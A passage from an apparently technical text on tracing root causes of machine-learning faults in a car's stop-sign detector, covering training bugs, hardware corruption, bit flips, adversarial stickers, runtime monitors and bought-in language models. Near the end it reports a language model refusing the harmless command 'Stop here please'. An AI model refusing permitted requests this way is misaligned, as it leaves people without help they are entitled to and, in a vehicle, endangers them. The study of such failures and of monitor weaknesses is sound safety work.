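Pre-processing faults are often simple mistakes. In another of Jahangirova and colleagues' cases, a program for recognising handwritten digits was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Its developer had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%.

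### Why many of these faults raise no alarm

Developers would investigate an accuracy of 10%, but most faults reduce accuracy far less, because the training algorithm adjusts the weights to suit whatever the code supplies. For example, the stop-sign developers' code might swap the red and blue channels of every image. The network they reuse from a truck learned from images with the usual channel order, so the swap makes some of that learning useless. Further training makes up for most of the loss, and the detector scores 0.91 instead of 0.94. That still meets the required 0.90, and the program reports no error.

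An engineer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position in the array. "That actually was a silent bug and it was running," the interviewee said. The interviewee could not explain how it ran.

Nobody knows in advance what score a correctly built detector would reach, whereas testers of ordinary software can usually work out the correct output. A score of 0.91 therefore does not look wrong. Scores also vary between training runs because the starting weights are random, so a small drop caused by a fault is hard to distinguish from chance. Jahangirova and colleagues ran faulty programs and their corrected versions 20 times each. In nine cases from one collection, the supposed correction made no statistically significant difference.

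Developers can catch some silent faults by training the network on about ten images. A working network should memorise them almost perfectly, so if it doesn't, that suggests a bug. But this check would not reveal swapped red and blue channels, because a network can memorise blue stop signs as easily as red ones.

### Bias, variance and the limits of a method

A model can make errors even when the training code has no bugs. Statisticians divide the expected error into bias and variance, which call for different remedies. Suppose developers want to estimate a sign's distance from the height of its box in pixels. They train two types of model on five different samples of images, then ask each for the distance of a sign 40 metres away. The figures are invented:

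| Model | Five estimates (m) | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 46, 47, 46, 45, 46 | 46 | 6 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| Very flexible curve | 31, 49, 40, 46, 34 | 40 | 0 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. For an estimate $\hat d$ of a true distance $d$, they add up to the mean squared error:

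$$E[(\hat d - d)^2] = (E[\hat d] - d)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat d)$$

The straight line has a high bias because distance is inversely proportional to the height of the box, so the true relationship is a curve. More images would not remove this bias. The flexible model is right on average, but each version depends heavily on the sample it learned from, and the car uses only one version. More images or a simpler curve would reduce the variation between versions. Making a model more flexible usually lowers bias and raises variance, although very large networks do not always follow this pattern.

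Developers can often tell high bias from high variance by comparing a model's scores on the training and validation images. Poor scores on both suggest high bias, or training that stopped too early. Good training scores with poor validation scores suggest high variance.

The straight line's bias is a defect that developers can fix by dividing a constant by the height of the box. Some error would remain because, with a typical camera, a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is only about nine pixels tall, so a box that is one pixel too tall already violates SR3, the requirement on position. Changing the loss function or learning rate would not increase the image's resolution. To overcome this limit, the developers need a sharper camera, a map, or measurements from several frames.

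Jahangirova and colleagues similarly count a functional insufficiency as a fault if its root cause is a human error in developing or training the model. The straight line would therefore count as a fault, unlike the shortage of pixels. Hyperparameters are harder to judge because a longer search could nearly always find slightly better ones. A sensible rule is to call a setting a fault if the model fails a requirement that it would have met with another setting the developers could reasonably have tried.

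### A taxonomy of 92 fault types

Humbatova and colleagues built the best-known classification of these faults. They studied programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, which are frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building and training networks). They read 1,059 items: 477 discussions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 582 issues, proposed changes and code changes from the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 149 of these concerned a fault specific to deep learning. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who described another 226 instances. The 375 instances fall into 92 types under five top-level categories.

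A further 21 developers then answered a survey on whether they had met the faults in each of 15 groups. The right-hand column gives the range across the groups in each category:

| Category | Example | Developers who had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Too many layers, where a network half as deep worked better | 24–81% |
| Tensors and inputs | An array of numbers (a tensor) with its rows and columns swapped | 62–67% |
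| Training | A loss function that favours one class at the expense of the others | 57–95% |
| GPU usage | Faulty transfer of data to the graphics processor | 52% |
| API | A missing or misplaced call to a function of the framework | 67% |

Developers most often confirmed problems with training data (95%), followed by hyperparameters and pre-processing (86% each) and the choice of model type (81%). Missing, redundant or wrong layers came last, at 24%. In 13 of the 15 groups, at least half of the respondents had encountered the faults. With 21 respondents, each person accounts for nearly five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

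Humbatova and colleagues' fault categories differ from the root-cause classes of a safety analysis. They put wrong labels and missing data under training, whereas a safety engineer would class these as faults in the training data. They also have no category for wrong requirements, and they exclude bugs in the frameworks themselves.

### Common faults are not necessarily dangerous

The frequencies in this taxonomy depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the online sources and five times in the interviews. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. A wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message that a developer can paste into a forum question, whereas a shortage of data produces no message. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed frequent Stack Overflow contributors, who all agreed that the site's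 questions do not fully represent the problems developers face.

Faults that crash a program are among the least worrying for safety, because a crashed program produces no model to put in a car. Suppose a company has 100 tensor-shape faults in a year, and its developers fix each one within an hour. It also has five faulty loss functions, one of which is used to train a detector that goes into cars and misses road signs in rain. Ranking these faults by frequency would put tensor-shape faults first, although only the faulty loss function endangered anyone.

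The survey's severity ratings do not solve this problem, because they reflect how severe the faults seemed to developers and do not measure harm. Of the developers who had met problems with training data, 61% called them critical, while nobody gave that rating to a badly chosen optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The respondents built many kinds of software, from financial programs to robots.

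The missing figures are hard to get from accident investigations, since even the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash does not establish what caused the misclassifications. Safety engineers can use the taxonomy as a checklist of possible causes, as Humbatova and colleagues intended for testers, but its frequencies are not estimates of risk.

### How real the published faults are

Researchers who develop tools for finding these faults need examples to test them on. Several groups have therefore published benchmarks, which are collections of faulty programs with corrected versions. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and excluded 185, some because the source had disappeared and others because the entry contained no actual fault. They checked the other 305 against four conditions:

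- The faulty code matches the code in the original report.
- The correction matches the one in the original report.
- The training data is the data that the report mentions.
- The training data is realistic, unlike a table of random numbers.

In the 2026 revision of the study, 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. For the digit recogniser, the benchmark's correction also changed two activation functions and the batch size, although the accepted answer on Stack Overflow had suggested neither change. A tool that reports a wrong activation function would then get credit for finding a fault that the original program did not have.

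The researchers tried to reproduce 90 faults. They had dropped the two conditions on training data for one benchmark, which contains only tensor-shape faults. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), close to the 52% in the 2024 version, and 29 of the 49 came from the tensor-shape benchmark. Most of the reproducible faults therefore stop the program, so they are of little use to someone looking for silent faults. The benchmarks also rely heavily on small tasks, and 52 of the faults with realistic data use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

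#### Whether artificial faults resemble real ones

Because few real faults are available, testers often create artificial ones, known as mutants. They might corrupt some training labels or lower the learning rate, then check whether the test set reveals the change. Some tools inject the fault before training, so it affects what the model learns. Others alter the weights or layers of a trained model, which is much faster because it requires no retraining.

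Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both approaches with 86 faults from public datasets. They trained each correct, faulty and mutated model five times. For each test input $t$, they calculated $K_F(t)$, the share of runs in which the correct model was right and the faulty one wrong. $K_M(t)$ is the same share for the mutant. Two measures compare these values:

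$$CS = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)}, \qquad IoU = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(K_M(t), K_F(t))}$$

Coupling strength, $CS$, measures how far the inputs that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. The overlap, $IoU$, also falls when the real fault affects inputs that the mutant does not. Suppose a mutant has values of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 on three images, and a real fault has 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The minimums add up to 1.0, so $CS = 1.0/1.4 = 0.71$ and $IoU = 1.0/2.4 = 0.42$. $IoU$ is lower because the mutant has no effect on the third image, which the model with the real fault always gets wrong.

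Mutants created before training were more realistic. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Even their overlap was low, with medians between about 0.15 and 0.25 depending on the type of mutation. If testers inject 20 faults into the stop-sign detector and their images reveal all 20, they have learned that the images are sensitive to those faults, but a real fault may mostly affect other images.

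Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect the comparison. Twenty-five of the 86 "real" faults come from the DeepFD collection, and Jahangirova and colleagues found that only two of the 36 DeepFD faults they analysed met all four conditions. Ahmed and colleagues checked that their faults were reproducible, but the code for a reproducible fault may still differ from what a developer originally wrote.

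### Bugs in the training frameworks

Developers can write correct code and still get a faulty model if the framework they use has a bug. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread the training of large language models over many processors. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results from a program that otherwise ran normally, and failures to build the software.

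Bugs that produce wrong results matter most for safety. In one case, Colossal-AI's data loader kept supplying the same text prompts instead of moving on to new ones. If a stop-sign detector's loader had this bug, the detector could train on a few hundred images while its developers believed it was using all 52,000. The training loss would fall as the network memorised those images. Only a poor validation score would suggest a problem, and the developers might blame the data.

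Yu and colleagues found that nearly all the root causes could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so symptoms are a poor guide to the cause. 48% of the fixes needed no more than ten lines of code. The study covers only bugs that users reported and developers fixed, so it omits silent bugs that nobody has noticed.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) examined 849 issues from the same three frameworks and identified 34 symptoms and 28 root causes. It found that 45.1% of the symptoms occur only in distributed frameworks. Someone training a small detector on one machine would avoid those symptoms but could still encounter the rest.

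### Hardware that corrupts training

A defective processor sometimes computes a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training a language model. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during training of its Gemini models.

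Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They configured the software so that healthy machines always produced identical results, which meant any difference came from corruption. When they trained language models from scratch, the defective and healthy machines produced nearly identical loss curves, but the models' weights gradually diverged.

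They also fine-tuned models on the machines, which means they trained an existing model further on a particular task. On one reading-comprehension task, the healthy machine's model was 90.8% accurate. On one defective machine, the loss jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model scored 0%. Most other defective machines produced models with normal accuracy, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if only the random seed had been changed. This is only partly reassuring, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed can behave differently under stress tests.

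The damage depends on where the corruption occurs. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated permanent chip defects in 7,664 training runs. They explain that training discards a wrong intermediate result after using it, whereas an error in a gradient, which sets the direction and size of a weight's next change, enters the model. The models withstood infrequent errors, but defects in critical parts of the chip could make training fail even at moderate error rates. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others cause lasting damage.

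*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes looking for suspicious weight updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This limited the damage from corruption in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues found that a checksum method did not detect corruption reliably, and suggested that repeating calculations on other hardware may be the best solution.

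All of these experiments used language models, so their rates do not transfer to a small camera-based detector, but the mechanism does. A random defect in the training computer becomes a systematic fault if it alters the weights that the manufacturer copies into every car. A flipped bit in one car's computer affects only that car and belongs with faults at inference.

### What clause 15 asks of tools

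Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their confidence in the frameworks and tools they use to build a model. ISO's table of contents for the August 2024 draft lists separate parts of the clause on AI development frameworks, tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and principles for training and evaluating models. The detailed requirements are in the paid text.

ISO 26262 already has a procedure for assessing ordinary software tools. Developers judge whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into the product or prevent them from detecting one, and how likely they are to notice the malfunction. The greater the risk of an unnoticed error, the more evidence they need that the tool works.

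By this reasoning, the stop-sign detector's training framework needs strong evidence that it works correctly. A bug in the framework can change the weights, and tests of the finished detector reveal the bug only if it lowers the score under conditions the test images cover. The script that calculates mean average precision needs checking too, because a bug in it could let a bad detector pass.

Developers can get some of this evidence from a method that Ma and colleagues describe for testing cloud machines. The provider runs a short, fully repeatable training job and compares the results with stored values known to be correct. The stop-sign developers could run a similar job before each training run and after every framework update. If the results differ but the software has not changed, that suggests a hardware fault. After an update, a difference may only mean that the new version adds numbers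 in a different order, so someone has to find the cause before storing new values.

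## Faults at inference

Many errors first appear when the finished detector runs in the car, even though their root cause lies in an earlier stage. Root causes in the inference class are mistakes in choices that developers control, such as how the car prepares its images, which chip it uses and how it handles a late output. The weather and stickers on signs are only triggering conditions, because developers cannot prevent them.

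| What appears in operation | Role | Usual root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | Triggering condition | Training data or specification |
| Gradual change in the world | Triggering condition | Specification, or no checks after release |
| Dirt on the lens | Triggering condition | Training data, or no rule for rejecting the frame |
| Damaged or misaligned camera | Fault outside the detector | Camera, its mounting or its checks |
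| Pre-processing that differs from training | Root cause | Inference |
| Precision lost in conversion | Root cause | Inference |
| Bit flip | Random hardware fault | Inference, if necessary protection was missing |
| Late output | Root cause if the computer is too slow | Inference |
| Miscalibrated confidence | Functional insufficiency | Training data, model building or conversion |
| Input made to deceive | Triggering condition | Model building or specification |

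### Unfamiliar inputs and a changing world

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs in operation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes two main types. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, for example because of the weather or a new camera. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new. More training images may be enough to deal with a stop sign in low sun, which is a covariate shift, but the round sign of a school-crossing patrol is a semantic shift and needs a change to the specification first.

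Neither shift necessarily causes an error. A detector trained on images of light rain may cope with heavier rain, and it may miss a sign on a dry day in an ordinary street. So an investigator who finds that a frame differed from the training images still has to show that the difference caused the miss.

The world can also change slowly after release. Suppose a road authority introduces a new stop-sign design and replaces 5% of its signs each year. The detector finds the old design in 97% of frames and the new one in 70%. After $t$ years its detection rate is:

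$$0.97 - 0.27 \times 0.05\,t$$

This falls below the 95% in SR1 after about 18 months, although nothing in the car has changed. If the authority had announced the design before development ended, the specification should have included it. Otherwise, the earliest thing the developers could have changed is how they check the detector in service, for instance by testing it every few months on recent images.

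Some differences come from the camera. Hawkins's pre-processing stage can reject frames with dead pixels, but a slightly misaligned camera delivers normal images. If the camera points one degree to the side, the system's estimate of the position of a sign 80 metres away is off by about 1.4 metres, which is enough to violate SR3. *FaultGene* (2026) simulates this fault on a hardware test bench by altering the recorded position and orientation of the sensors.

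### The haze limit

Hawkins's selected model meets its required score only up to a haze level of 0.5, and the robustness requirement does not define "high" fog on that scale. If high fog corresponds to 0.8 and a car misses a stop sign at 0.7, the fog is the triggering condition. The root cause could be the training data, the model, or a domain definition that allowed such fog.

The answer depends on whether a better detector was possible with the same camera. Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so investigators could show people the frames in which it missed the sign. The people should look at the frames rather than the road because their eyes may see further through fog than the camera does.

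If people can find the sign in the frames, the frames contain enough information, and the developers can retrain the detector with more images of dense fog. If the new model reaches 0.90 at a haze level of 0.7, the root cause was in the training data, because the data requirements already called for every viable combination of conditions. If it does not, the next possible causes are the network and its training settings. If people cannot find the sign either, more images would not help, and the root cause is in the specification, which allowed the car to rely on this camera in fog too dense for the sign to show in the frames.

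The testers also knew about the limit before release. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the vehicle-level team when the AI system fulfils a requirement in only part of its input space. He suggests that the teams might then renegotiate the requirement so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. If the developers reported the limit and the vehicle-level team left the domain unchanged, the missed sign belongs under specification, even if better data might have helped. If the team had instead excluded haze above 0.5 and the pre-processing stage had failed to reject the frame, the root cause would be at inference.

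### Differences between the development computer and the car

A network can adapt to swapped red and blue channels during training, but if the swap occurs only in the car, a network trained on red stop signs receives blue ones. Smaller differences are easier to overlook. For example, the car's software may shrink images by a different method than the developers' software did, which can blur the lettering on distant signs.

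Hawkins lists a requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 to identify differences between the development and target environments and assess their effect on safety. Developers can do part of this by running the same raw frames through the development and target versions of the software and comparing the results at each stage. Delseny and colleagues mention two concerns of this kind, the effects of floating-point computation and the predictability of response times, but do not analyze either.

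Another difference arises when developers convert the weights to a more compact format. Training usually uses 32-bit numbers, whereas many chips for vehicles work fastest with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If these values cover weights from −1.28 to 1.27, they are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.004 rounds to zero. A single rounding error of this kind has little effect on the model's output, but thousands together can have a significant one.

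In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) converted three versions of a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene. Each version used a different activation function, the formula that a layer applies to its sums. The version with the sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped curve, lost significant accuracy. A standard correction for the conversion works only with functions made of straight segments, so the researchers had to train this version a little further to recover its accuracy.

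The chip's accelerator also could not compute the sigmoid function, and this version processed only 0.59 frames a second, compared with 22.68 and 19.83 for the other two. At that rate, the stop-sign car would travel about 24 metres between frames at 50 km/h, so it would process two frames in the 48 metres before it has to brake. A test that only counted correct frames would not reveal the problem.

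These mismatches are systematic faults, and they are root causes because the developers could have avoided them. Testing the converted model on the target chip, with raw frames from the vehicle's camera, should reveal most of them.

### Bit flips

Radiation or a low supply voltage can change a single bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back. What follows depends mainly on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $f$. For ordinary values it represents:

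$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1 + f)$$

If the lowest bit of the fraction flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference. If the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −0.5. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the exponent rises from 126 to 254 and the weight becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The effect also depends on the original value. In a weight of 1.5, the same exponent flip produces "not a number", and every calculation that uses the weight then also returns "not a number". *TreeFI* (2026) therefore divides weights into ranges of similar values before choosing where to inject faults, and tests most heavily in the ranges that matter most.

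A corrupted weight can affect the whole image because a convolutional network applies each filter at every position. If the fault makes a weight very large, the filter can produce very large sums across the image. The ReLU activation function sets negative sums to zero but passes positive ones on unchanged. Filters in the next layer usually combine the outputs of all the filters in the previous layer, so the corruption spreads to their outputs too. A sigmoid activation function limits the damage because its output never exceeds 1.

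Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected up to 1,550 single-bit flips into each layer and counted the pixels whose class changed. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. A flip in the highest exponent bit changed the class of 35.45% of the pixels on average with ReLU, 17.85% with the sigmoid and 15.02% with a piecewise-linear version of the sigmoid. The last layer was especially sensitive. It adds a number, called a bias, to the score for each class. A flip in a positive bias could make the network assign that class to every pixel, and a flip in a negative bias could keep it from assigning the class at all. A stop-sign detector with such a fault could label the whole image as a stop sign or miss every stop sign.

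Removing redundant filters made the ReLU network more vulnerable, and the average share of changed pixels over all tested bit flips rose from 4.21% to 6.16%. Converting the smaller network to integers then reduced the share to 0.76%, because an 8-bit weight cannot become extremely large. The biases remained sensitive because they still had 32 bits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) also found that parts of a network that use 32-bit data were more sensitive than those that use 8-bit data.

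How long a bit flip affects the output depends on where it occurs. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) injects faults separately into the stored weights and into activations, which are the intermediate results for each input. A flip in an activation affects the current frame, and the network computes new activations for the next one. But if the flip is in a stored weight, even one caused by a single particle, it affects every frame until the computer reloads the weights.

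#### Flips in a driver-assistance network

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such flips affect a whole vehicle. They connected Supercombo, the network in the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, to a driving simulator. They flipped two bits at a time because standard error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit but can detect, not repair, two.

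Such a system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. The researchers searched for pairs that would cause the largest errors in acceleration or steering, and injected them either at random times or at critical moments, such as when the car was close to the one ahead. They ran each combination of four driving scenarios and five fault types 20 times, for a total of 400 simulations of 60 seconds each.

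| Flipped bits | Time of injection | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Selected | Critical moment | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Random flips were almost harmless, as one would expect if most of them hit minor bits. The high rates come from a deliberate search for the worst bits, so they do not mean that 85.5% of real double flips would cause a collision. They show that a few bits need far more protection than the rest, and that a test with random flips would probably miss those bits. Zhao and colleagues also consider attackers who flip bits on purpose, and the worst case is the relevant one for that threat.

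Developers can't control radiation, but they can choose error-correcting memory and have the car reload its weights when the memory detects a double bit flip. If they left out protection needed to meet the tolerable failure rate, that omission is the root cause. If the protection was adequate and a rare flip still got through, investigators should record a random hardware fault as the root cause.

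### Late and missing outputs

A correct output can arrive too late to be useful. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the detector takes that long and the object database treats the sign's position as current, the error exceeds the 1.2-metre limit in SR3. Recording the time of each frame lets the database correct for the car's movement. This doesn't work for long delays, and *FaultGene* counts a frame as lost once its delay exceeds what the perception model can tolerate.

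If the computer is always too slow, the root cause is the choice of computer or network, and no triggering condition is needed. If delays occur only in busy streets because the software sorts through more candidate boxes there, the busy street is a triggering condition. The root cause is still at inference if the developers measured the average delay in quiet scenes and never looked for the longest delay.

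Bit flips outside the weights can also stop outputs from arriving. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) studied a network that runs directly in hardware at a particle-physics experiment. They injected 1,442,840 flips across 211,245 signals and looked for deadlocks, timeouts and damaged data packets. Their estimates of the average time to failure differed by up to 78.7%, depending on whether they monitored only the final output or checked that each stage was still active.

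A worksheet of failure modes in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) includes a failure to produce any output. This failure is dangerous for the stop-sign car if the database treats a missing list of boxes the same way as an empty one. An empty list means that the detector found no signs, but when the list is missing, it is unknown whether there are any. A detector crash could then be mistaken for a junction with no signs.

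### Misleading confidence

Engineers call a detector well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Testers usually check this by sorting detections into groups with similar scores and calculating the expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$, $n$ is the total number of detections, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of detections in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average score. A value of zero means the average score equals the share of correct detections in every group.

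This average can hide poor calibration in rare conditions. Suppose that every detection has a score of 0.9, and that 95% of detections come from clear weather, where 90% are right, and 5% come from fog, where 60% are right. Overall, 88.5% are right, so the calibration error is only 0.015. In fog the error is 0.3, and the decision component gives far too much weight to those detections. The measure also leaves out missed signs, because a sign without a box has no score.

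Poor calibration is a functional insufficiency that fog may expose rather than cause. It often comes from the training data, for example when developers balance the classes of sign and the detector learns the wrong frequencies. It can also arise at inference, such as when converting the model to 8 bits lowers most scores slightly. If the developers keep the old threshold of 0.5, the car will then miss signs that the original model would have reported.

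### Inputs made to deceive

An attacker can change what the camera sees without touching the training data. Small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. Suppose one of its sums covers 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. A sum of 0.8 in favour of a stop sign becomes −0.2, although nobody would notice the change in the image. On a real road the attacker cannot adjust individual pixels, so they would have to use stickers or paint that still work from different distances and angles.

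Dario and colleagues treat attacks that alter an image as errors on familiar inputs, because the altered image resembles the training data. A check for unfamiliar images may therefore fail to detect these attacks.

A sign altered with stickers is a triggering condition, and the detector's sensitivity to the alteration is an insufficiency. Developers can reduce this sensitivity by training on altered images, but no known method removes it completely. If the specification required resistance to stickers and the developers skipped this training, the root cause is in model building. If the specification did not mention deliberate changes to signs, the root cause is in the specification.

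### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the detector while the car is driving and can discard an output or put the car into a safe state. The monitor can fail by missing an error or by rejecting a correct output (a false alarm). Many false alarms come from unfamiliar frames that the detector handles correctly. A false alarm can also be dangerous if the car responds by braking on a fast road.

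Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended operating conditions. The second rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections to find signs of error. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

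| Monitor | Errors rejected (share of all images) | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of error in the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors but discarded 40.8% of all images. The errors they caught affected 9.7% of all images, whereas discarding 40.8% of images at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. Of the images the monitors accepted, 17.7% still contained an error, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

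The network was wrong on 29.3% of the images with the heaviest artificial fog. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught nearly all of these errors (28.1% of the images), but it also rejected another 66.6% on which the network was right. These extra rejections are false alarms if the monitor is supposed to predict errors, but correct if it is supposed to enforce the intended operating conditions, which exclude fog.

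*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by how many wrong outputs they discard, because a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs very well and still give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training data often contains examples the model gets wrong, so a monitor that treats all training data as safe will accept similar inputs.

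#### Predicting missed objects

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. When three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs were used instead, the figure was only 65.1 to 65.5%.

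Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the new monitor, because it was trained on examples of missed people and the three methods were not. In bad weather, where it would matter most, the monitor raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Running a second large network also takes time, so the monitor could delay the outputs.

#### Rules as monitors

A monitor can also check outputs against a written rule. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested this rule in 100 ordinary and 100 difficult runs in a driving simulator. The detector broke the rule without warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In one, glare from low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames.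 The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian before the glare.

That example also suggests that a rule of this kind has nothing to check if a detector never finds a stop sign, because there is no earlier track to compare with.

In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the rule and suggest adding another rule that forbids classifying a pedestrian as a statue. But the new rule depends on what the object really is, which a monitor in a car could check only with data from another sensor.

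The 100 ordinary runs produced no false alarms. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs. At that rate, one-minute runs would produce a false alarm about every 28 minutes.

A missed alarm explains why the detector's error reached the rest of the car, but it is not the root cause of that error, which would have occurred even without the monitor. Investigators should therefore record the missed alarm separately and look for its cause, which may be a gap in a rule, a badly chosen threshold or a bug.

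### Models bought from outside

Some developers propose using large language models, or vision-language models that also accept images, to help control vehicles. A vehicle maker usually buys such a model from an AI company and cannot inspect its training data. If a vision-language model misses a British stop sign in fog, the vehicle maker may be unable to find out whether the training data included such images.

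*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety work into upstream and downstream parts. Upstream work concerns the general-purpose model and is done mostly by the company that trained it. Downstream work concerns the model's use in a particular vehicle, and the vehicle maker has to do it without the records of data and training that it would have for its own detector.

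Researchers tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive, in which a speech-recognition program transcribes the driver's words and a language model chooses a command for the car. They tried 30 spoken commands with each of four language models.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
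| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 1.5 km |

Feakins and colleagues treat these delays as a problem that falls under ISO 21448. They blame Gemini's long delays on its reasoning steps and consider reasoning models unsuitable for vehicles. One model in one configuration is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and a faster model might avoid the problem. But speech recognition alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, so even an instantaneous language model would have responded too late in an emergency.

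Feakins and colleagues treat a second group of errors as problems of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with the request. The other three models chose the stop command. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and Feakins and colleagues see this answer as excessive refusal, which may only be annoying in a chat window but is dangerous in a car.

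Some wrong commands originated outside the language model. In one run, the speech-recognition program transcribed "Slow down and move to the right lane" as an empty text, and the system with Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane. The developers of the surrounding software could have prevented this by rejecting empty texts.

The models' choices matched a simple set of keyword rules in 57 to 70% of cases. Feakins and colleagues rightly warn against treating this match rate as accuracy, since the rules themselves respond to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. The test used only 30 commands, so it can show that these errors occur but not how often.

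According to Feakins and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in a few short sections and suggests measures such as adversarial testing, written values and reward modelling, in which developers train a model on judgements of its behaviour. A vehicle maker can test a model it has bought and give it written instructions, but reward modelling is expensive and usually done by the AI company.

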